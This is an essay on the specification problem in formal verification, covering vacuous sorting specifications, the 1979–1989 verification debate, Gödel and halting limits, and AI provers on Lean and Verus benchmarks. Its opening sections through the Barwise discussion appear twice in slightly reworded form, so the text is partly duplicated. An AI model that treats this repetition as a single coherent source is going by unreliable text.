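# The specification problem: what formal proofs leave for people to decide, and whether people can specify what they want

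## What does a formal proof establish, and what does it leave open?

The specification problem is the gap between what people want from a program, a theorem or an AI system and what they manage to write down. It is easiest to see in formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that a program does what a written statement requires. Such a proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. But the proof shows only that the program satisfies the written statement, and the statement can be wrong. For a long time few people had reason to care, because proofs about real software took years of expert labor. AI systems that write proofs are changing that, and some researchers now argue that deciding what to prove will be the main job left for people.

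A *specification* is a written statement of what a system, program or theorem must satisfy, and it is formal if its language has an exact mathematical meaning. *Intent* is what the person asking wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *formal proof* spells out every step so that a program, the *proof checker*, can accept or reject it. The *kernel* is the part of the checker that determines the final result, and designers try to keep it very small. The *formal statement* is the exact proposition proved, including the definitions it relies on. Much recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs), together with Mathlib, its shared library of mathematical definitions and theorems.

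Engineers also distinguish *verification*, which means showing that a thing satisfies its specification, from *validation*, which means finding out whether the specification matches the intent. A formal proof can do the first but not the second, because the intent is in somebody's head.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers, one that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". Formally, this means that for any positions i and j in the output, if i < j, then the number at position i is no greater than the number at position j.

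A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. An empty list contains no pair of numbers that could break the rule, so the proof takes one line, and the proof checker correctly accepts it. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also satisfies the specification.

Logicians say that the rule holds *vacuously* for the empty list. A whole statement is vacuous if it is true only because nothing can meet its conditions. For example, a theorem that begins "for every non-empty list of length zero" is true of any program. Testing the program against its specification would not reveal the problem either, because its outputs would pass a check for ascending order even on a million random lists. Finding the problem requires validation, in which someone looks at an output and notices that the numbers are missing.

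The specification must also require that every number occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. Requiring only that "the output has the same elements as the input" could allow a program to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, losing one of the 3s. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, a Substack essay on verified software, uses the stronger condition, requiring an ordered list that is a permutation of the original.

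For plain numbers, the two conditions fix the output completely, since only one list satisfies both. But they don't limit running time or memory. A program could try every ordering of the input until it finds an ascending one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so a computer that tried a billion per second could need 77 years, and the proof would still be valid. When the items are more than plain numbers, the conditions also leave the order of equal items open. If customer orders are sorted by city, either of two orders from Lyon may come first, though a user who had already sorted the list by date would probably want the earlier one first.

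These omissions are easy to fix once someone has noticed them, but others are harder to foresee. Diminished Capacity gives the example of cryptographic devices. Paul Kocher discovered that an attacker can work out information about a device's secret keys from the time or power it uses to encrypt something. An engineer could correctly prove that the device computes the right output for every input and still miss this. The essay proposes treating verification as a ratchet, where engineers add each newly discovered property and prove it while keeping the old ones. That seems right, but it depends on someone finding the missing property, and on the finding not being too expensive.

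### The statement, the environment and the checker

A proof can part from intent in three places, and the sorting example has so far been about only one of them, the statement.

Another is the *environment model*, the assumptions a proof makes about hardware, networks, users and the physical world. A proof about the sorting program will normally assume that the processor executes each instruction as designed and that memory does not change by itself, but cosmic rays flip bits and power supplies glitch. Engineers can reduce the risk by using error-correcting memory, or by running the same calculation on several machines and comparing the answers, but no proof about the program can remove it.

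The last place an error can enter is the checker, which might accept a proof of something false if its kernel has a bug. Every proof has a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, shows how large this base can be. Its developers wrote and verified it in Coq, another proof assistant, then extracted the code into the language OCaml to run it. *Diminished Capacity* points out that the extraction step had not been proved correct, and neither had the OCaml compiler or (probably) the operating system underneath. Even so, when researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, they found large numbers of bugs in the ordinary ones and very few in CompCert, none of them in the part that the proof covered.

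### The debate of 1979 to 1989

Computer scientists have argued for decades, often angrily, about what program verification can establish. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that it was bound to fail, mainly for a social reason. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, put it in their own terms, use it and generalize it. In their view, nobody would do that with a verification, which is long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is provably correct, but not how dependable or safe it is, within what limits it will work, or what happens outside them.

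Two points they made almost in passing bear more directly on specification. The first is that the requirement for a program starts out informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". They thought this self-evident and were distressed to find it controversial. The second is that the specifications of working software look nothing like the specification of a sorting program. The payroll of the French National Railroad needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications for real systems were often about as large as the systems themselves and changed daily or hourly.

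Their forecast has held up less well. They ruled out fully automated verifiers and wrote that the verifier's message would never read "VERIFIED". Yet Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system, as fully verified in all its functions. The social argument also weakens once a machine can read the 20,000 lines, at least on the narrow question of whether the proof is valid. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper at the time in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later said that it made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He objected that it presented the choice as one between sensible engineering without verification and a version of verification that only its most naive advocates believed in. The blog Computational Complexity (2021), reporting on a later debate about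 it, lists reduced funding for verification among the paper's effects.

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) discussed the informal step much more fully in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for physicians worried about accidental nuclear war. Smith began with October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon. The people assessing the threat knew the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York, and decided an attack was very unlikely.

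Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have helped. Designers write both the specification and the program in terms of some model of the world, and a proof shows only that the two agree. If the model leaves out the moon, the program can match its specification perfectly and still set off the alarm. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

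His small example is close to the sorting program. The specification requires a program that takes a number C and produces A and B such that A × B = C. You prove that your program satisfies it, try 14, expect 2 and 7, and get 1 and 14. So you add that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. It isn't obvious when you would have added enough conditions. Smith asked his audience to imagine ordering a refrigerator from a supplier who need only satisfy the letter of the contract. If you specified a temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, at most 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic meter, the supplier could send you a cooled plastic bag, or a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. The contract can also be too strict, because a perfectly good refrigerator fails the temperature condition once someone unplugs it. Smith thought human contracts work because people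 interpret them using common sense that nobody writes down.

Smith also asked whose intent a program should match, but did not try to resolve the question. In his example, the people want peace, the President thinks that means a strong defense, the Defense Department thinks that means nuclear weapons, and some steps later a technician writes code to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The code may do exactly what the technician intended without serving what the people wanted. Smith still thought proofs were useful, largely because trying to produce one forces people to set out their model explicitly and exposes simple bugs.

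In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that no deduction could guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a machine. One can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical cause of physical events. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

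In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten verification researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, replied that this was a straw man. They said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about how programs execute on hardware, and that many technical papers carefully stated the limits of proof. Fetzer answered that C. A. R. Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had made that promise in their writings, though not in those words.

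Bevier, Smith (a different Smith) and Young gave the more interesting reply, in a letter that Barwise (1989) discusses at length in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. They treated verification as a physical science whose aim is accurate prediction. They argued that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but the gap is small, and anyone who rejects verification because of such gaps must also reject physics. Barwise, a logician, largely agreed. He thought the limits Fetzer had identified were real but common to all applied mathematics.

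Hoare wrote in 1969 that one can in principle find out from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". Barwise left out the last four words when he quoted this sentence in his article, and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that restoring them settled nothing, because "environment" could mean the actual surroundings of a physical computer or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's claim is defensible if the word means the model, but false if it means the actual surroundings.

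Barwise then drew a distinction that I think matters more than anything in Fetzer's article.

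## What does a formal proof establish, and what does it leave open?

The specification problem is the gap between what people want from a program, a theorem or an AI system and what they manage to write down. It is easiest to see in formal verification, where people prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone tested. But it shows only that the program meets the specification, and the specification can be wrong. For a long time few people had reason to care, since proofs about real software took years of expert labor. AI systems that write proofs are changing that, and some researchers now argue that deciding what to prove will be the main job left for people.

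A *specification* is a written statement of what a system, program or theorem must satisfy, and it is formal if it is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. *Intent* is what the person asking wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *formal proof* spells out every step so that a program called a *proof checker* can accept or reject it. The *kernel* is the part of the checker that ultimately accepts or rejects a proof, and designers try to keep it very small. The *formal statement* is the exact proposition proved, including the definitions it relies on. Much recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs), with Mathlib, its shared library of mathematical definitions and theorems.

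Engineers distinguish *verification*, which means showing that a system satisfies its specification, from *validation*, which means finding out whether the specification matches the intent. A formal proof can verify a system but can't validate its specification, because the intent is in someone's mind.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". Formally, this means that for any positions i and j in the output, if i < j, then the number at position i is no greater than the number at position j.

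A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no pair of numbers that could break the rule. The proof takes one line, and the proof checker correctly accepts it. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also satisfies the specification.

Logicians say that the rule holds *vacuously* for the empty list. A whole statement is vacuous if it is true only because nothing can meet its conditions. For example, a theorem that begins "for every non-empty list of length zero" is true of any program. Testing the program against its specification would not expose the problem either, because the program would pass even if we ran it on a million random lists and checked each output for ascending order. Finding the problem requires validation, in which someone looks at an output and notices that the numbers are missing.

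To fix this, the specification must also require every number to occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. Requiring only that the input and output contain the same numbers would let a program turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, losing one of the 3s. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, a Substack essay on verified software, uses the stronger condition, requiring an ordered list that is a permutation of the original.

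For a given list of plain numbers, only one output satisfies both conditions, but the conditions don't limit running time or memory. A program could try every ordering of the input until it finds an ascending one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so a computer that tried a billion per second could need 77 years, and the proof would still be valid. When the items are more than plain numbers, the conditions also leave open the order of equal items. If a program sorts customer orders by city, either of two orders from Lyon may come first, though a user who had already arranged the list by date would probably want the earlier one first.

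These omissions are easy to fix once someone notices them, but others are harder to foresee. Diminished Capacity gives the example of Paul Kocher's discovery that an attacker can infer information about a cryptographic device's secret keys from the time or power it uses to encrypt something. An engineer could correctly prove that the device computes the right output for every input and still miss this weakness. The essay proposes treating verification as a ratchet, in which engineers add each new property and prove it alongside the old ones, without losing any. That seems right, but it depends on someone finding the missing property before its absence does too much harm.

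### The statement, the environment and the checker

A proof can part from intent in three places, and the sorting example has so far been about only one of them, the statement.

Another is the *environment model*, which is the set of assumptions a proof relies on about hardware, networks, users and the physical world. A proof about the sorting program will normally assume that the processor executes each instruction as designed and that the memory does not change by itself. In real machines, cosmic rays flip bits and power supplies glitch. Engineers can reduce the risk by using error-correcting memory, or by running the same calculation on several machines and comparing the answers, but no proof about the program removes it.

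A bug in the checker's kernel might also lead it to accept a proof of something false. Every proof has a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, shows how large this base can be. Its developers wrote and verified it in Coq, another proof assistant, and then extracted the code into the language OCaml to run it. Diminished Capacity points out that the extraction step had no proof behind it, and neither did the OCaml compiler or (probably) the operating system underneath. Still, when researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, they found large numbers of bugs in the ordinary ones and very few in CompCert, none of them in the part that the proof covered.

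### The debate of 1979 to 1989

Computer scientists have argued for decades, often angrily, about what formal proofs establish. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail, mainly for a social reason. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, put it in their own terms, use it and generalize it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would do that with a verification, because verifications are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program is provably correct, but not how dependable or safe it is, within what limits it will work, or what happens outside them.

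Two of their other points bear more directly on specification. First, the requirement for a program starts out informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". They thought this self-evident and were distressed to find it controversial. Second, they observed that the specifications of working software look nothing like the specification of a sorting algorithm. The payroll of the French National Railroad, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications for real systems were often about as large as the systems themselves and changed daily or hourly.

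Their forecast has held up less well. They considered fully automated verifiers out of the question and wrote that the message would never read "VERIFIED". Yet Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system, as fully verified in all its functions. The social argument also weakens once a machine can check the 20,000 lines, at least on whether the proof is valid. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper at the time in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later said it made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He objected that it presented a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a version of verification that only its most naive advocates held. The paper was still influential. The blog Computational Complexity (2021), reporting on a later debate about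 it, lists reduced funding for verification among its effects.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985), a paper for a congress of physicians worried about nuclear war, discusses the informal step much more fully. It begins with October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the threat knew that the system was new and that Khrushchev was in New York, and decided that an attack was very unlikely.

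Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have helped. Designers write both the specification and the program in terms of some model of the world, and a proof shows only that the two agree. If the model leaves out the moon, the program can match its specification perfectly and the moon can still set off the alarm. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

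His small example is similar to the sorting program. The specification requires a program that takes a number C and produces A and B such that A × B = C. You prove that your program satisfies it, try 14, expect 2 and 7, and get 1 and 14. So you add that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. It isn't obvious how many more conditions you would need. Smith asked his audience to imagine ordering a refrigerator from a supplier who need only satisfy the letter of the contract. If you specified a temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, at most 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic meter, you could receive a chilled plastic bag. The contract would also allow a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. It can be too strict as well, because a good refrigerator fails the temperature condition soon after someone unplugs it. Smith thinks human contracts work because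 people interpret them using common sense that nobody writes down.

Smith also asked whose intent counts, but did not try to answer. The people want peace, the President thinks that means a strong defense, the Defense Department thinks that means nuclear weapons, and some steps later a technician writes code to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The code may do exactly what the technician intended. Smith still thought proofs were useful, largely because trying to produce one forces people to make their model explicit and exposes simple bugs.

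The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that no deduction could guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a machine. One can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical cause of physical events. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten verification researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, replied that Fetzer was attacking a straw man. They said he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about how a program would execute on hardware, and that many technical papers stated the limits of proof carefully. Fetzer answered that C. A. R. Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two leading figures in the field, had made that promise in their writings, though not in those words.

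Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) gave a more interesting reply in a letter that Barwise (1989) discusses at length in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. They treated verification as a physical science whose aim is accurate prediction. A physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but the gap is small, and anyone who rejects verification because of such gaps would have to reject physics too. Barwise, a logician, largely agreed. He thought the limits Fetzer had identified were real but common to all applied mathematics.

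Hoare wrote in 1969 that one can in principle find out from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". Barwise quoted the sentence in his article without those four words, and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that restoring them did not settle the question, because "environment" could mean the actual surroundings of a physical computer or a mathematical model of them. If Hoare meant the surroundings, Fetzer was right. If he meant the model, proof is possible, but its usefulness depends on how well the model matches the machine.

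Barwise also distinguished between a correct program, which carries out a given algorithm, and a correct computer system, which does its intended job in the world. Proving that a system is correct would also require a reliable model of its surroundings and users. He thought that modeling a user's beliefs and desires would be far harder than modeling the solar system.

Paulson now replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing. The seL4 developers still test performance and the code whose correctness their proof assumes. They also validate verified code by testing whether its interface is what they intended. Ladkin's mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019) gives a refutation in a few lines. Verification compares a program with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, the proof is immediate, so verification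 is possible. The refutation works, but it relies on a specification that nobody would want.

Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later described the limit of formal proof almost as Smith had. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

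### The argument since AI

The quarrel of the 1980s was largely about whether anyone could produce proofs for real programs and whether anyone would read them. Brando Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, expects this part of the difficulty to shrink. He starts from a colleague's worry that AI models generate text faster than any human can read it, so people skim, trust and move on. He replies that in mathematics nobody has to read all of it.

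Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The statement fits on a line, but the proof runs to hundreds of pages, and most people could never check it. If someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person has to check only that the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem. That still takes attention. For example, Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a statement that omits "positive" is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Miranda warns that autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, is hard, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. But checking a translation takes much less work than checking the proof.

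Generalized beyond mathematics, the argument goes like this:

1. Checking a formal proof is cheap and reliable, because a kernel does it automatically.
2. AI systems will find the proofs.
3. So the errors that remain lie in the statement, including its definitions and assumptions.
4. People struggle to state what they want.
5. So stating what they want becomes people's central task.

Miranda makes most of this argument. For the second step, he can point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. On the fourth, he is more hopeful than the argument requires, calling the part left to humans one "we're equipped to handle". The pessimism comes from software engineering. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls the difficulty of specifying goals one of two overwhelming obstacles to programming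 with AI, and regards prompting a model as a form of requirements engineering, one of the toughest disciplines in the field. Computational Complexity also places the difficulty in programs, because for most mathematical statements it is clear what you want to prove.

Miranda also cautions that some true statements have no proof and that people may not be able to hand over wanting to a machine. But he thinks most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed formally. Each of the five steps could fail independently, and the following sections examine them in turn, beginning with whether a proof always exists.

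## Can everything that can be specified be proved?

The claim that AI systems will find the proofs can be true only if the proofs exist. There may be no program that satisfies a given specification. Even if a program does satisfy it, there may be no proof of that, or the proof may cost more than anyone will pay. The impossibility results date from the 1930s and won't change, but proofs have become much cheaper since 2025.

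### A specification that no program satisfies

We can completely specify a program H that takes the text of any program p and an input x, always finishes, and outputs "yes" if p eventually stops on x and "no" if p runs forever. H would be useful because it would detect every program that hangs, but Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that H can't exist.

If you had H, you could write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite, running forever if H returns "yes" and stopping if it returns "no". When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H returns "yes" and stops if H returns "no", so H is wrong either way.

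In this case, a proof at least shows that there is no point in looking further. Ordinary specifications can also be impossible to satisfy, usually because they contain a contradiction that their writers didn't notice. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write and verify whole software repositories, let the agents submit a formal proof that no implementation could satisfy a given specification, or that several specifications clash although each is satisfiable alone. Together with a similar check on the reference code, this exposed several errors in the benchmark that manual review had missed.

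### True statements without proofs

Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. In the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, it is this:

> Let T be a formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a sentence and its negation), whose axioms a program can list, and which can prove the elementary facts of whole-number arithmetic. Then there is a sentence in the language of T that T can neither prove nor disprove.

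In Quanta Magazine's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean* (2026), the philosopher Panu Raatikainen concludes that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths even about the positive integers. An infinite set doesn't either, if a program can list its axioms.

The theorem is about what can be proved in a particular system T, though people often shorten it to "some true statements have no proof". A sentence that T can't prove may be easy to prove in a stronger system, and you can always get one by adding the sentence to T as an axiom. But there will also be a sentence that the stronger system can't prove.

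For software, the halting problem gives a more direct version. Suppose T could prove every true statement of the form "program p never stops on input x", and no false ones. Then you could build H by running p on x while searching through all possible proofs in T for one that p never stops on x. One of the two would eventually succeed. Since H can't exist, some program never stops although T can't prove it. That program satisfies the specification "this program must keep running", but nobody can prove in T that it does.

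Such programs can be fairly small. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols and a finite list of states, each with a rule for what to do next. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described one with just under 8,000 states whose behavior cannot be settled in ZFC, the standard set theory on which most mathematics rests. Others have since brought the number below 1,000. One way to build such a machine is to have it work through every possible proof in ZFC and stop if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever. But a proof in ZFC that it runs forever would also prove that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Nor can ZFC prove that the machine stops, unless ZFC proves false things about what programs do.

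Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, so one can prove in Lean that this machine never stops. But if Lean's logic is consistent, one cannot prove in Lean that a machine searching for contradictions in that logic never stops.

None of this should much worry someone who wants to verify a payroll system. Logicians built these machines so that a particular set of axioms could not prove how they behave. People write ordinary programs with some idea of why they will work, and that idea is often most of the proof. This makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that they will come across a true but unprovable specification by accident.

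### Proving one chosen program

In 1953 Henry Rice proved a theorem that seems to limit verification even more. It concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. "Sorts every list correctly" is such a property, so no checker can correctly decide whether any given program sorts every list correctly.

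Rice's theorem rules out a method for deciding correctness that works on every program, but people can still prove that one chosen sorting program is correct. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a position paper by Amrollahi, Karimi, Miranda and colleagues, explains that a proof checker only has to decide whether a given proof about a program is valid, not whether the program is correct.

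Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers can be proved to stop on every input, even though the halting problem has no general solution. The program replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. Each remainder is smaller than the one before, and whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever, so the program must eventually stop.

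If a program is hard to prove correct, programmers can also write another that meets the same specification. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a reference algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler but less efficient one, which was allowed because the specifications did not cover efficiency. The agents proved all 250 specifications about their own programs, but only 201 when they had to use the reference code.

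### Does it matter whether reality is continuous?

Miranda writes that the impossibility results apply to discrete, countable systems, so they may not apply in the same way if reality is continuous. He regards the question of whether reality is discrete or continuous as unfalsifiable, and concludes that the worry is real in theory but that in practice we can't know whether the results apply.

An engineer who writes specifications in Lean faces the same limits whether the universe is continuous or discrete, because the conditions of Gödel's theorems concern the axioms and what one can derive from them. A proof in Lean is a finite string of symbols, and so is a statement in Lean about the flow of water, even if the water is perfectly continuous.

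Alfred Tarski showed that a mechanical procedure can settle every statement that speaks only of real numbers, using addition, multiplication and order. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra proved the central result behind this procedure in about 1,500 lines of Lean. Completeness is possible here because the language cannot single out the whole numbers. Adding the sine function, which is zero exactly at the multiples of π, makes it possible to single them out again, so incompleteness returns. Whether incompleteness applies depends on how much the language can express, and it applies to any language that can describe arbitrary programs.

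### The price of a proof

For most of the history of verification, the main practical obstacle was the cost of labor. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core. By 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Each line of code had required 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs.

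Kleppmann's economic argument is that, for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Developers also have less reason to pay for proofs because users usually bear the cost of the bugs. He expected AI to make the proofs cheaper than the bugs. A language model's mistakes do little harm when a checker rejects every invalid proof, and the spread of machine-written code gives people more reason to want proofs. When he wrote this in December 2025, an expert still had to guide the model, and he thought full automation was a few years away.

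In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof settling a long-standing question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. John D. Cook, in his blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), estimated how many hours of human labor the Lean version would have taken. He started with a 2005 rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours, assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, and multiplied by the 166 pages of OpenAI's paper to get 132,800 hours. OpenAI needed 17 hours, which Cook calls a reduction of four orders of magnitude.

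It probably isn't, because the factor of 20 is a guess and the comparison is between hours of human work and elapsed hours on an unknown number of machines. A reader commenting on the post put the computing bill at one to two million dollars, without giving a source, and estimated that this would pay for about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On those figures the saving is a factor of 13, which is large but far below 8,000. Some results also still have to wait for verification. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Buckmaster, who leads separate work on fluid equations, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished.

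Software may be the harder case. Cade Metz reports in the New York Times that startups hope to use AI to cut the work of verifying software from years to hours or days. He adds that training AI for this is significantly harder than training it for mathematics, because software is messier.

### Passing tests and proving correctness

AI systems learned to write code that passes tests well before they could prove it correct. Amrollahi and colleagues give a formula for how easily tests miss a rare bug. If a bug affects a fraction ε of inputs and you draw k test inputs at random, every test passes with probability (1 − ε)^k. For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests all pass about 90% of the time. Good testers don't choose inputs at random, but they still have to think of the right ones. For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search had a bug that appeared only on very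 large arrays, which nobody had tested. The code added two positions together before halving the sum, and on those arrays the sum overflowed.

They measured the gap on two sets of small programming tasks in Lean, Verina (189 tasks) and VeriBench (153). For each task, a model received the specification and wrote a program. If the program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification. If those failed, it had up to 50 more to prove that the program violated the specification on some input.

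Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that passed the tests on 142 of the Verina tasks, but proved only 29 of them correct. GPT-5.1 passed on 136 and proved 35. On VeriBench, 60 of Opus's programs and 44 of GPT-5.1's passed the tests, but each model proved only one correct. Neither model found a counterexample to any program that had passed. The unproved programs may all be correct, so they shouldn't be counted as bugs that the tests missed. The experiment shows how often these models could write a program that passed the tests but couldn't establish whether it was correct.

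### How often AI systems succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) is the broadest comparison across languages. It gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof for each. The models usually had five attempts at a task and received the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
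|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny and Verus both pass most of the logical work to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to build much more of the proof itself. Verus checks Rust programs, where numbers have a fixed size and can overflow, so there is more to prove. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the Lean scores were low because the models had trained mainly on mathematical proofs. They also inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations of the original specifications, so in these cases the model had not proved what the benchmark was meant to test.

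These scores were soon out of date. When Verina came out in 2025, the best model proved 4.9% of its tasks on the first attempt. By October 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had resolved all 189, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), working inside a system that lets it split a proof among many copies of itself. "Resolved" means that it proved either the statement or its negation. An earlier system from the company Harmonic resolved 183 of the tasks but proved only 160, and showed that the other 23 statements were false as written. The tasks are also easy by professional standards, because they come from introductory programming exercises, according to *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026).

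VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, was also solved within months. When it appeared in May 2026, GPT-5.5 could write a correct program for 92% of the problems in one attempt, but given the program and its specification, it could write an acceptable Verus proof for only 14%. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) then translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. A second run tried a cheaper model first and used Opus only for the theorems that model failed to prove, and its recorded cost was $643.

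The jump from 14% to 100% overstates how much the models improved. GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no tools, while Opus could run Lean as often as it liked and had up to three hours per theorem. The company behind the study, Asymptotic, also makes the verifier. Restating the problems could also have introduced errors. Test suites could confirm only 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications, and AI agents reviewed the rest, in some cases only by sampling. Still, when Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one. For short programs that already have a specification, the effort of producing a proof is now barely a reason to go without one.

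Results for larger software are less settled. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) contains 500 proof tasks from real Lean projects, where a proof may depend on definitions spread over many files. Lwin ran general-purpose coding agents on 100 of these tasks. Without special tools, the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI solved 93 to 100 of them, for $68 to $157 in total. If a proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, the agents solved 82 to 89. Part of the difference arises because the projects themselves contain lemmas (intermediate results) that nobody has fully proved.

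In these tasks somebody has already written the program and divided the proof into lemmas. Ye and colleagues tested agents without that help. The agents received 43 repositories containing 2,705 specifications, and had 90 minutes for each repository to write the code and prove that it met them all. GPT-5.5, the best performer in August 2026, satisfied 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Nine of the other 16 had more than ten specifications left, which often depended on the same few missing facts about the program as a whole. A program with most of its specifications proved can still have a bug in the part that is left.

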